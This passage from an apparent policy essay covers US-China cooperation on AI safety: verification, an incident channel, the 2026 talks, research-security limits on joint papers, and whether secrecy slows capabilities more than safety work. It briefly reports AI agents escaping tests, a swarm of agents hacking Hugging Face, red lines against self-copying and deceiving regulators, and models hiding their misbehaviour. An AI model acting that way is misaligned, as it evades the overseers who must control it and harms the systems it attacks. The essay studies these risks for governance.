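Chinese officials might suspect that recording devices designed only by American engineers also sent secrets to Washington, while American officials might suspect that devices designed only by Chinese engineers had a hidden way to report false figures. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

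During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements. The Open Skies Treaty later let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. These rules let each side learn only what both had agreed to show.

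No method for AI was nearly as mature in 2025. Methods for measuring the use of computing power were at an early stage, and methods for mathematically proving that software meets a specification did not yet work on language models.

### Tests that both sides accept

Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, while an American laboratory finds that it refuses 70%. The Americans may have tried harder to get around its safeguards, asked in English instead of Chinese, or used a different list of dangers. Neither government could tell from the two figures whether the model was safe.

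To get comparable results, the laboratories would have to agree on which dangers to test for and write matching tasks in both languages. They would also need shared rules for how hard testers should push a model and what counts as a failure. Each could then test a few models that both can download. They could look for the cause of any differences in their results before moving on to models that only one of them can examine.

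American and British government institutes have gone further than this by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. But the two countries are close allies, so their experience is a poor guide to what the US and China would accept.

### A shared definition of an incident

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Whether a similar event should trigger a warning to Beijing depends on how the two countries define an incident. Suppose Washington reported every case in which agents escaped from a test, while Beijing reported only cases that caused serious damage. If Beijing then sent no warnings for a year, Washington would not know whether Chinese agents had stayed under control or had escaped without causing serious damage.

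The two sides would therefore need to agree on a definition, a threshold for severity, who sends the warning, what it contains and what the recipient does next. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

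A phone line may not be enough. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

A common definition would also let researchers compare incident records from different countries. Existing public databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss incidents that companies keep private.

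### How much do the two countries agree on?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

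The researchers read the documents in the original languages and extracted 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. They sorted the passages by risk and governance method, using categories adapted from a database at Georgetown's CSET. Two researchers then independently judged whether the countries' positions on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

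| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

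The moderate rating for evaluations doesn't reflect an important difference in what the two countries tested for. Both wanted standard tests before and after a model's release. But the Chinese state think tank CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused more on how much a model would help someone beyond what they could already do with the internet. A model that refuses to name a nerve agent could pass a test for forbidden content and still help a chemist who avoids the obvious words.

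The findings are also out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Chinese positions have changed too. CAICT added loss of control to its tests in 2026. The ratings may be wrong for today's governments, but the differences the study found are still a useful list of issues to resolve.

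A more basic limitation is that overlap shows where talks would be easy, not necessarily where they would do the most good. Two governments that already agree on transparency for users may have little to gain from discussing it.

### Weighing the risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues asked where cooperation would be least risky. They considered verification, protocols (written rules and best practices, including standards for reporting incidents), shared infrastructure such as computers and software, and evaluations. For each area, they asked whether joint work might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

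| Area | Advancing AI in general | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if checks cover only known facts | Possible, for example when inspectors visit a data centre | Hidden ways to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely when they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | Little, though countries may push standards that favour them |
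| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps only slightly | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible through methods for getting the most out of a model | High for cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

They concluded that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. The reasoning is clearest for protocols, since writing down what everyone already knows gives little away. How much verification reveals depends more on the method. Checking a watermark on an AI-generated image reveals almost nothing, but letting foreign inspectors into a data centre could reveal how its owners protect it.

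The conclusion about evaluations also depends on what they test. Sharing tests for false or biased content carries little risk, but sharing tests for hacking ability could help a rival improve that ability. Governments are often least willing to discuss the dangers that most need comparable tests.

The paper by Bucknall's group is a structured argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. It also isn't independent of the study of overlap, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both. Neither paper has an author at a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might weigh the same risks differently. Still, the two papers share some practical starting points. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on external audits and watermarks, and Bucknall's group treats both as forms of verification.

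### What joint work has produced

So far, researchers from the two countries have mostly produced shared statements and definitions rather than working tools. The most relevant example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. One meeting led to the Ditchley Statement, which called for coordinated action on AI risks. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a later meeting in Beijing set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without permission or deceiving regulators. Participants at a meeting in Venice then identified verification as a possible area for joint research.

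These statements have been more specific than most official ones, since a red line at least gives researchers some idea of what to test for. But joint statements rarely record who proposed what, so it is hard to tell how much came from the Chinese scientists.

The *Singapore Consensus* has the same limitation. Researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab helped steer the 2026 edition, so they had a say in the priorities, but it is unclear which ones they argued for.

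The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has wider official backing. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, worked together on its interim edition in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The second full edition was published in February 2026. A shared summary of the evidence gives negotiators a starting point, but it doesn't commit any government to a test or a threshold.

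The Chinese contribution is easier to identify in the Tsinghua–Brookings glossary, because each side brought its own definitions. The glossary is modest work, but an incident channel would be unusable without something similar.

Chinese companies have also made commitments. Zhipu AI signed the company safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, even though China did not join the governments' statement there. Seventeen companies signed voluntary commitments that CAICT released that year.

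### The government talks of 2026

Official cooperation has been slower. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the governments had to set up a new dialogue.

Reports differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, but Lim and Kok report that they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Both accounts may be right if the agreement was only in principle.

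US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent wanted to discuss protocols for out-of-control agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

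Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but they used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese text about AI. The difference may only be branding, but officials would have to make sure that both terms cover the same incidents.

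Before the next session, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards comparable evaluations. But public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

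Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a computer suggested.

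It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place. AsiaOne mentions neither a session nor any progress on the incident channel. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. He called the channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

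### Could officials replace academics?

Official talks might not need academic contact. Economic officials led the September session, and a warning about a runaway agent would have to come from a government or a company. Sun argues that the incident channel only requires the two sides to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the plan.

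In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as an example of sharing by one side alone. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and some AI safety methods could spread in the same way.

The opposite view is that officials depend on researchers to work out what they can usefully agree on. Scientists at the International Dialogues discussed red lines and verification in 2024, two years before the governments set up their incident channel, though this doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the officials. Someone also has to write the test questions and check measuring devices for hidden flaws, and people who have read each other's code and argued over each other's results are better prepared to do it.

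Academic contact has also been steadier than the official dialogue, which had to start again after a change of president. From 2017 until at least 2022, American safety researchers wrote more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues cite.

The incident channel could probably survive a complete break between universities, because it mainly needs officials who answer the phone and a short list of events worth calling about. Comparable evaluations and verification would suffer more. Governments could send their own scientists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests, but scientists who had never met the other side's researchers would need years to learn how it builds and tests its models. Ending joint papers alone would do little harm to this work, since most of the results so far came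 from meetings. A ban on shared conferences and travel would do much more, unless it exempted safety talks.

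## What would cutting the ties protect?

Cutting scientific ties would protect American military technology more than it would protect anything in AI safety. Congressional investigators have found thousands of papers that federally funded Americans wrote with colleagues in China, but most were about subjects such as materials, biology and electronics. Even the strongest advocates of tighter rules mostly want to bar particular institutions, topics or uses of public money, and rarely ask for a complete break.

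### Know-how for the Chinese military

The security case for cutting ties starts from a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. An American who helps a civilian engineer in Harbin might also be unknowingly helping a missile designer.

*CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the majority staff of two House committees, found 8,829 papers from the previous decade that credited Pentagon funding and had a Chinese-affiliated author. More than 2,000 of them had authors in China's defence research and industrial base. *Fox in the Henhouse*, published by the House Select Committee on China in September 2025, covers about 1,400 such papers from June 2023 to June 2025, just over half with defence-linked partners.

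Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, used a stricter test. They counted only laboratories that they judged the Chinese government to have designated for defence research, and found 1,793 papers that Americans wrote with 45 of them between January 2019 and July 2025. Three aerospace materials laboratories accounted for a third of the papers. Another laboratory, with 62 papers, belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex. American universities can easily miss these connections, because only two of the 45 laboratories have the word "defence" in any English version of their names.

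Stoff and his co-authors admit that co-authorship is a crude measure, and it doesn't show that the Chinese military gained anything. The House committee has one piece of evidence that is more direct. According to documents it obtained, which are attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a 12-year partnership with a Pentagon-funded American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Chinese institutions may exaggerate their successes to impress their superiors, but the documents are still hard to dismiss.

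### How many of the papers concern safety?

None of these counts has a category for AI safety. The closest is "AI and autonomy", one of the topics the House staff used to sort the 8,829 papers.

| Topic of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, 2014–2024 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced materials | 2,194 | 25% |
| Biology and biotechnology | 1,759 | 20% |
| Microelectronics | 1,106 | 13% |
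| Atomic and molecular physics, and optics | 904 | 10% |
| AI and autonomy | 695 | 8% |
| Directed energy, nuclear and high-energy physics, hypersonics | 121 | 1% |
| All other topics | 2,050 | 23% |

By ETO's count, about 4.5% of American AI papers concern safety. At that rate, the 695 papers on AI and autonomy would include about 31 on safety, or 0.4% of the total. The Pentagon may fund safety research at a higher rate, but even five times as many papers would be less than 2% of the total.

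Papers on the topics closest to weapons are rare too. The committees' argument depends mainly on dual-use research, such as work on an alloy that could be used in an airliner or a missile.

The evidence on surveillance is more directly about AI. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, have written about 3,000 papers with foreign co-authors since 2020, more than a quarter of their 11,000 papers. (The Shanghai institute is separate from Shanghai AI Lab, which helped make SALAD-Bench.) The examples in NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) include software for tracking people or objects through video, but critics of the laboratories chose the examples,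 so they don't show how much of the joint work is useful for surveillance.

Safety and military research can also overlap. One of the House committee's case studies is a 2025 paper on decision-making, written by researchers at two American universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. The US Navy grant that funded it was for planning missions by swarms of autonomous machines that can withstand attack. Robustness researchers study much the same problem in civilian systems.

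A government could also use safety methods to control its own people. Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values". In *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that China's AI rules are an instrument of political control. Safe RLHF, the Peking University training method, penalises whatever its annotators mark as harmful, so it could work just as well on criticism of the Communist Party. But the Peking University group developed it without an American partner, so an earlier ban on joint papers would not have prevented it.

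### What a published paper leaves out

The usual reply to the security case is that the results will be public anyway, so it seems pointless to stop a Chinese engineer from helping to write a paper she can read next month. American policy has long followed this reasoning for unclassified basic research, and the House staff accept it for most fields.

They argue that it fails for sensitive technology, because researchers learn much more than they publish. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. A paper on defending a chatbot might report only the settings that worked, while a co-author would also know about the forty that failed and how the team noticed that its test was broken.

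The House staff's AI case study is about a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades. By late 2020 he had returned to China full-time, where he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute has recruited more than 30 leading scientists who studied at American or British universities, many of them from his old research group. A company he had started earlier filed more than 100 patents, including one for recognising the same pedestrian in different images and videos. No one could have rebuilt his team just by reading his papers, which were public.

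The losses that Aghion and colleagues measured among Chinese researchers after 2018 also suggest that American co-authors contribute something that papers don't.

The Quincy Institute argues that cutting ties doesn't slow China. Joint US–China papers in all fields fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, and during those years China overtook the United States in the most cited 1% of papers. But China might have risen even faster with more American partners, as those losses imply. So a cut would probably hold back some Chinese research, as its advocates say, though Jia and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese partners lost ground too.

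The reply that everything is public therefore doesn't hold for tacit knowledge. But a ban on joint papers would not have stopped the Los Angeles professor from moving to Beijing with his skills. Tacit knowledge probably also matters less in safety research than in making lasers or alloys, because safety researchers often release the data, code and models that others need to repeat their work.

### American money and Chinese partners

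Another complaint is that American taxpayers are paying for a rival's research. Of the 1,793 papers Stoff and colleagues examined, 313 acknowledged federal funding, from grants worth $943.5 million. Nearly 72% of the money came from the National Science Foundation, which mostly supports basic research. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) gives a total of more than $2.5 billion for the 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers.

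These totals cover whole grants, and nobody knows how much the joint work alone cost. The $943.5 million comes to about $3 million per paper, far more than a typical paper costs, because one grant can pay for many papers, students and machines. The money also went to American institutions. But Stoff and colleagues left out grants whose value they couldn't find, and some authors may not have named their funders.

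Some researchers have also hidden their Chinese ties. The House Select Committee on China released *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) along with more than 700 pages of investigators' records on cases that included undisclosed Chinese posts and pay. Better enforcement of disclosure rules would deal with such cases without ending honest collaboration.

Prosecuting theft would not deal with lawful transfers, which worry some critics more. In testimony to the Senate, Stoff (2025) called it misleading to say that China is stealing secrets from academia, because its methods often involve no espionage or theft under American criminal law. If he is right, prosecutors can't solve most of the problem, and the government would have to restrict some work that is now legal.

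### Pressure on researchers

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all citizens and organisations to help the intelligence services. The House committee argues that Beijing uses such laws, along with pressure and rewards, to make researchers pass on what they learn abroad. A scientist in Boston whose parents live in Chengdu might find it very hard to refuse.

The committee also cites official Chinese directives that encourage scholars abroad to use foreign laboratories for Chinese projects and to file patents in China. These show what the government wants, but they don't amount to coercion or show how often the government threatens anyone. The think tank ITIF, which strongly favours slowing China's technological progress, concedes in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026) that nobody knows what proportion of Chinese students steal research or pressure their classmates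 to follow the party line.

Ending collaboration would do little to protect the scientist in Boston, since her parents would still be in Chengdu. A ban on new arrivals would reduce the number of people at risk in future, but ITIF opposes one because it expects the students would go to other countries, and because those who stay in America deprive China of their talent. The share who stay is uncertain. ITIF cites Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most of the AI researchers they followed stayed, but also a 2024 study in which only 43% of Chinese students in the United States intended to stay.

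### Chinese models with security flaws

Exchange might also help Chinese companies whose models are unsafe to use. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That ratio could mean failure rates of 60% and 5%, or of 12% and 1%, which are very different risks. He also argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the party, so wide use of Chinese models would give Beijing leverage over foreign users. In November 2026 two House committee chairmen focused on dependence in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

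These are reasons to be careful with the models, but they have little bearing on joint research. According to Remler, Chinese developers catch up partly by training on the answers of better American models. They can do that without help from a university.

None of Remler's six recommendations would cut academic ties. For example, he wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of each advanced Chinese model, and the Energy Department to attack the models in classified tests. Both would be much harder if cutting ties ended access to new Chinese models.

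### Beijing's reasons, and what contact reveals

Chinese officials also have security reasons to limit exchange. According to Remler, Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems pick up Western political values from their training data and could subtly influence users. China's 2025 framework for AI safety lists "challenges to existing social order" and the safety of supply chains among its risks. Xi Jinping also wants technological self-reliance, so that American pressure can do less damage. China already depends less on foreign partners. The Quincy Institute reports that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to less than 18% in 2023.

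Ending collaboration would also hide Chinese work from Americans. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that government talks on AI show Washington where China is going. Chow reported that she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was arguing for contact, but a Chinese security official could use the same point to argue against it.

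Contact provides good information only if both sides are open. The House staff cite a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, in which 26% had been refused access to archives. China has also restricted foreign access to CNKI, its largest database of academic papers. These barriers probably matter more to historians than to AI safety researchers, who can download many Chinese papers, datasets and models.

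### A total cut or narrower limits

House investigators say they want to end only collaborations connected to China's military and defence industry, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. Such limits already have some effect. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that audits of major universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations of concern, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). ITIF would set limits by topic, keeping the US–China science agreement but restricting it to subjects such as endangered species and excluding others such as electric vehicles.

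The table compares these options with broader cuts. The percentages are the rough estimates given above for the share of the safety literature that readers outside China would lose.

| Measure | What it would protect | What it would miss | Cost to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| End all access | Unpublished know-how and new American papers and models | Skills people already have; help from other countries | About 10.5% |
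| End all joint papers | Know-how that co-authors share | Published results; people who move | About 1.5% |
| Bar designated defence laboratories | Know-how most likely to reach weapons designers | Other laboratories that work for the military | Close to zero |
| Bar all defence-linked universities | Know-how at a much wider range of institutions | Transfers through companies and other universities | Up to most of the cost of ending joint papers |
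| Bar sensitive topics | Weapons-related skills at any institution | Work with unexpected military uses | Small, unless the list covers AI in general |

A total cut would protect the most, but only if other countries joined it. If only American laboratories stopped working with Chinese researchers, those researchers could work with Europeans instead. According to ITIF, after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in business, while Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29% to 31%. Skills are harder to replace than components, so a scientific break might work better than the trade restrictions did, but Huawei's experience suggests that China would invest heavily in substitutes.

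Narrow limits would prevent most of the harm only if the most dangerous work is concentrated in a few places. Stoff and colleagues' designated laboratories account for only about 7% of the roughly 27,000 papers that Americans wrote with military or defence-linked Chinese institutions over nearly the same period. Stoff and colleagues warn that some laboratories they left out may be just as risky.

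Lengthening the list would quickly affect safety research. The House committee's definition of China's defence research base includes about 60 universities that a defence agency helps to supervise. A ban on all of them would cover Peking and Tsinghua, two of the most important Chinese universities for AI safety. Even a shorter list of the seven universities closest to the defence industry would include the Harbin and Beijing institutes of technology, which helped make SALAD-Bench. Americans could still download its test questions, but they couldn't work with those institutes on the next set.

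A compromise could bar the designated laboratories completely and the other defence-linked universities only from sensitive topics. Researchers at Peking University and Stanford could then still study chatbots together. But unless the rule made an exception for testing safeguards, they might lose SafeProtein, because a list of sensitive topics would probably include dangerous proteins.

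## Why might secrecy slow capabilities more than safety work, or less?

Secrecy would help safety research only if it slowed capabilities research by a larger fraction than it slowed safety research. General secrecy probably wouldn't do this, because leading AI companies can manage without open papers more easily than small safety groups can. Secrecy that exempted safety results would be more likely to, but many results are useful for both safety and capabilities.

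The safety argument for restricting exchange, unlike the military one, is that withholding methods, code or trained models could delay dangerous AI systems everywhere until researchers know how to control them.

### Why capabilities might slow more

AI developers build on each other's published methods. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. If companies stopped sharing their work, they would waste effort rediscovering each other's results. A secretive company might also find it harder to hire, because talented researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

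Secrecy might slow safety work less than capabilities. Bostrom expects researchers to share safety work fairly openly whatever happens elsewhere in AI. More openness would then speed up capabilities more than safety, and by the same reasoning more secrecy would slow capabilities more. This holds only if safety results stay open, but a complete break with China would cut off safety papers along with everything else.

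Bostrom thought that openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He worried more that it would bring competitors closer together. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six extra months. A company with a nine-month lead could do the work and still be ahead, but a company with a three-month lead would have to skip the work or fall behind. Secrecy could therefore help by preserving a lead, even if it didn't slow the leader, as long as the leader chose to spend that time on safety.

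A narrower argument concerns misuse. After OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, critics borrowed the principle from computer security that publishing a software flaw helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reply in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that software flaws usually have quick, easy fixes, while AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

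Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and public oversight of laboratories, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy.

### Why safety work might slow more

Publication matters most to people who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of ability when discussing attackers, but the idea applies to researchers too. A leading AI company has its own research staff and computing power, so it would find many methods without help. A four-person safety group at a university might be able to use those methods but not afford the experiments that led to them.

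Smaller AI companies are also in this position, and secrecy could slow them considerably. But the leader usually determines when a new capability first arrives, so slowing its followers does little to delay that arrival.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a similar point about releasing models rather than papers. When a company withholds a model, others try to build or steal a substitute, or use a foreign release. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, withholding the model would still be holding back more of the defenders (50%) than of the attackers (39%).

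Those rates are assumptions. Commey doesn't conclude that releasing a model is better, since release also helps casual attackers, who have few substitutes, and can't be undone. But if safety groups take longer than leading companies to find substitutes for unpublished research, secrecy would likewise hold them back longer.

Safety work may also need outside criticism more. Secrecy keeps outsiders from making a system either safer or more capable, but Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety. It is obvious when a model can't write working code, while weak safeguards may go unnoticed until someone attacks the model. Outsiders may notice what the developers missed, and they have less reason to put a company's profits ahead of public safety.

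More recent work supports parts of this argument. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI tools may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness, gives Gemma Scope, Google's set of sparse autoencoders, as an example of an open tool that could help safety researchers. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that developing AI with human-level abilities in secret would increase the danger of losing control of it and concentrate power.

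### The break-even condition

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a dangerous capability would normally arrive after T years. If secrecy slows capabilities research by a fraction k, the capability arrives after T/(1 − k) years instead. If secrecy also slows safety work by a fraction s, researchers do only (1 − s) times as much of it each year. The total amount of safety work done before the capability arrives therefore changes by the factor

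(1 − s) / (1 − k)

Secrecy increases the total only if s is smaller than k.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a capability is ten years away and researchers finish 100 safety projects a year, or 1,000 before it arrives. If secrecy slows capabilities by 5% and safety work by 20%, the capability arrives after about 10.5 years, but researchers finish only 80 projects a year, or about 842 in total. They complete 16% fewer projects despite having an extra half-year.

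The table compares this example with three others, also invented.

| Situation | k | s | Factor | Safety work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General secrecy, and companies rely on their own staff | 5% | 20% | 0.84 | 16% less |
| General secrecy, and companies need open papers as much as safety groups do | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | No change |
| Safety results exempt, and companies rely on their own staff | 5% | 2% | 1.03 | 3% more |
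| Safety results exempt, and companies need open papers | 20% | 5% | 1.19 | 19% more |

By the estimate given earlier, readers outside China would lose about 1.5% of the safety literature if joint US–China papers ended, and about 10.5% if all access ended. If safety work slowed by the same fractions, a ban on joint papers would help only if it slowed capabilities by more than 1.5%, and a complete break only if it slowed them by more than 10.5%. The slowdown would also have to reach the companies at the frontier, which are mostly American. A break that held back only Chinese laboratories could have a k close to zero.

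### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all safety work as equally useful, but some of it, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities, can't start until someone has trained the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development therefore harms safety research directly, because researchers have half as long to work with each model if companies replace their models twice as quickly. Slower development would give researchers more time with each model, and an extra month with the newest model could be more useful than a month with an old one.

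That benefit depends on who can use the new models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while 20% expected a public release. If the first group is right, safety staff inside the companies could continue their work, but outside researchers would lose all access to the newest models. A single average for s would hide this difference between company staff and outside researchers.

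The formula also assumes that researchers do the same amount of safety work each year. Bostrom thought in 2017 that safety research was probably growing faster than capabilities research, which is a reason to value delay. If safety research grows by 20% a year, the loss in the example with k at 5% and s at 20% shrinks from 16% to 10%, because the extra half-year comes at the end, when the field is largest.

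Growth also raises the break-even point. With k still at 5% and the capability ten years away, secrecy would help as long as s stayed below about 11%, compared with 5% in the simple version. If the capability were only two years away, the limit would be about 6%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for secrecy much more if dangerous AI is still a long way off.

The formula leaves out misuse and the size of the leader's advantage. Even if secrecy reduced total safety work, it might still help by keeping a dangerous method from criminals or giving a careful company time to finish its tests.

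### Publishing safety and withholding capabilities

The obvious way to make secrecy slow safety work less than capabilities is to publish safety results and withhold the rest. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. But it is hard to decide which results count as safety results.

Secrecy is hard to apply to capabilities alone when the same research also improves safety, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop it as a way to make systems do what people want, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. People prefer answers that are harmless, clever and useful, so a better way of learning from their ratings can make models both safer and more capable. Safe RLHF rates harmlessness and helpfulness separately, yet it improved both. If an official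 had to approve that paper for publication, they couldn't easily remove the parts that make models more helpful.

Other kinds of safety research can also advance capabilities. Researchers in scalable oversight, for example, look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't fully check, and the same methods could provide better training signals for more capable models. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues more broadly that there is no standard way to separate capabilities work from alignment work, and gives interpretability as an example of research that serves both.

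Companies may already be withholding some safety research to avoid helping less careful competitors catch up. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* reports, based on several unnamed accounts, that frontier laboratories keep some of this research internal, though its author is much less sure that this is the motive. A comment on the post suggests that companies won't publish scalable oversight research by default because it is too useful for capabilities. This evidence is thin, but if it is right, Bostrom is too optimistic in expecting safety work to stay open anyway.

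A compromise would be to publish evidence without the full method. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate evidence about a system's safety from details of its capabilities. A company could then keep some details of its model private and still support its claim that a safeguard works. This would help outsiders check the claim more than it would help them build a better safeguard.

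### Do safety tests measure something separate?

An exemption would be easier to apply if a test could show whether an advance improved safety or only general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many existing tests can't distinguish the two. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers began with 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results that best captures the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, this score explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation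 of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
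| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
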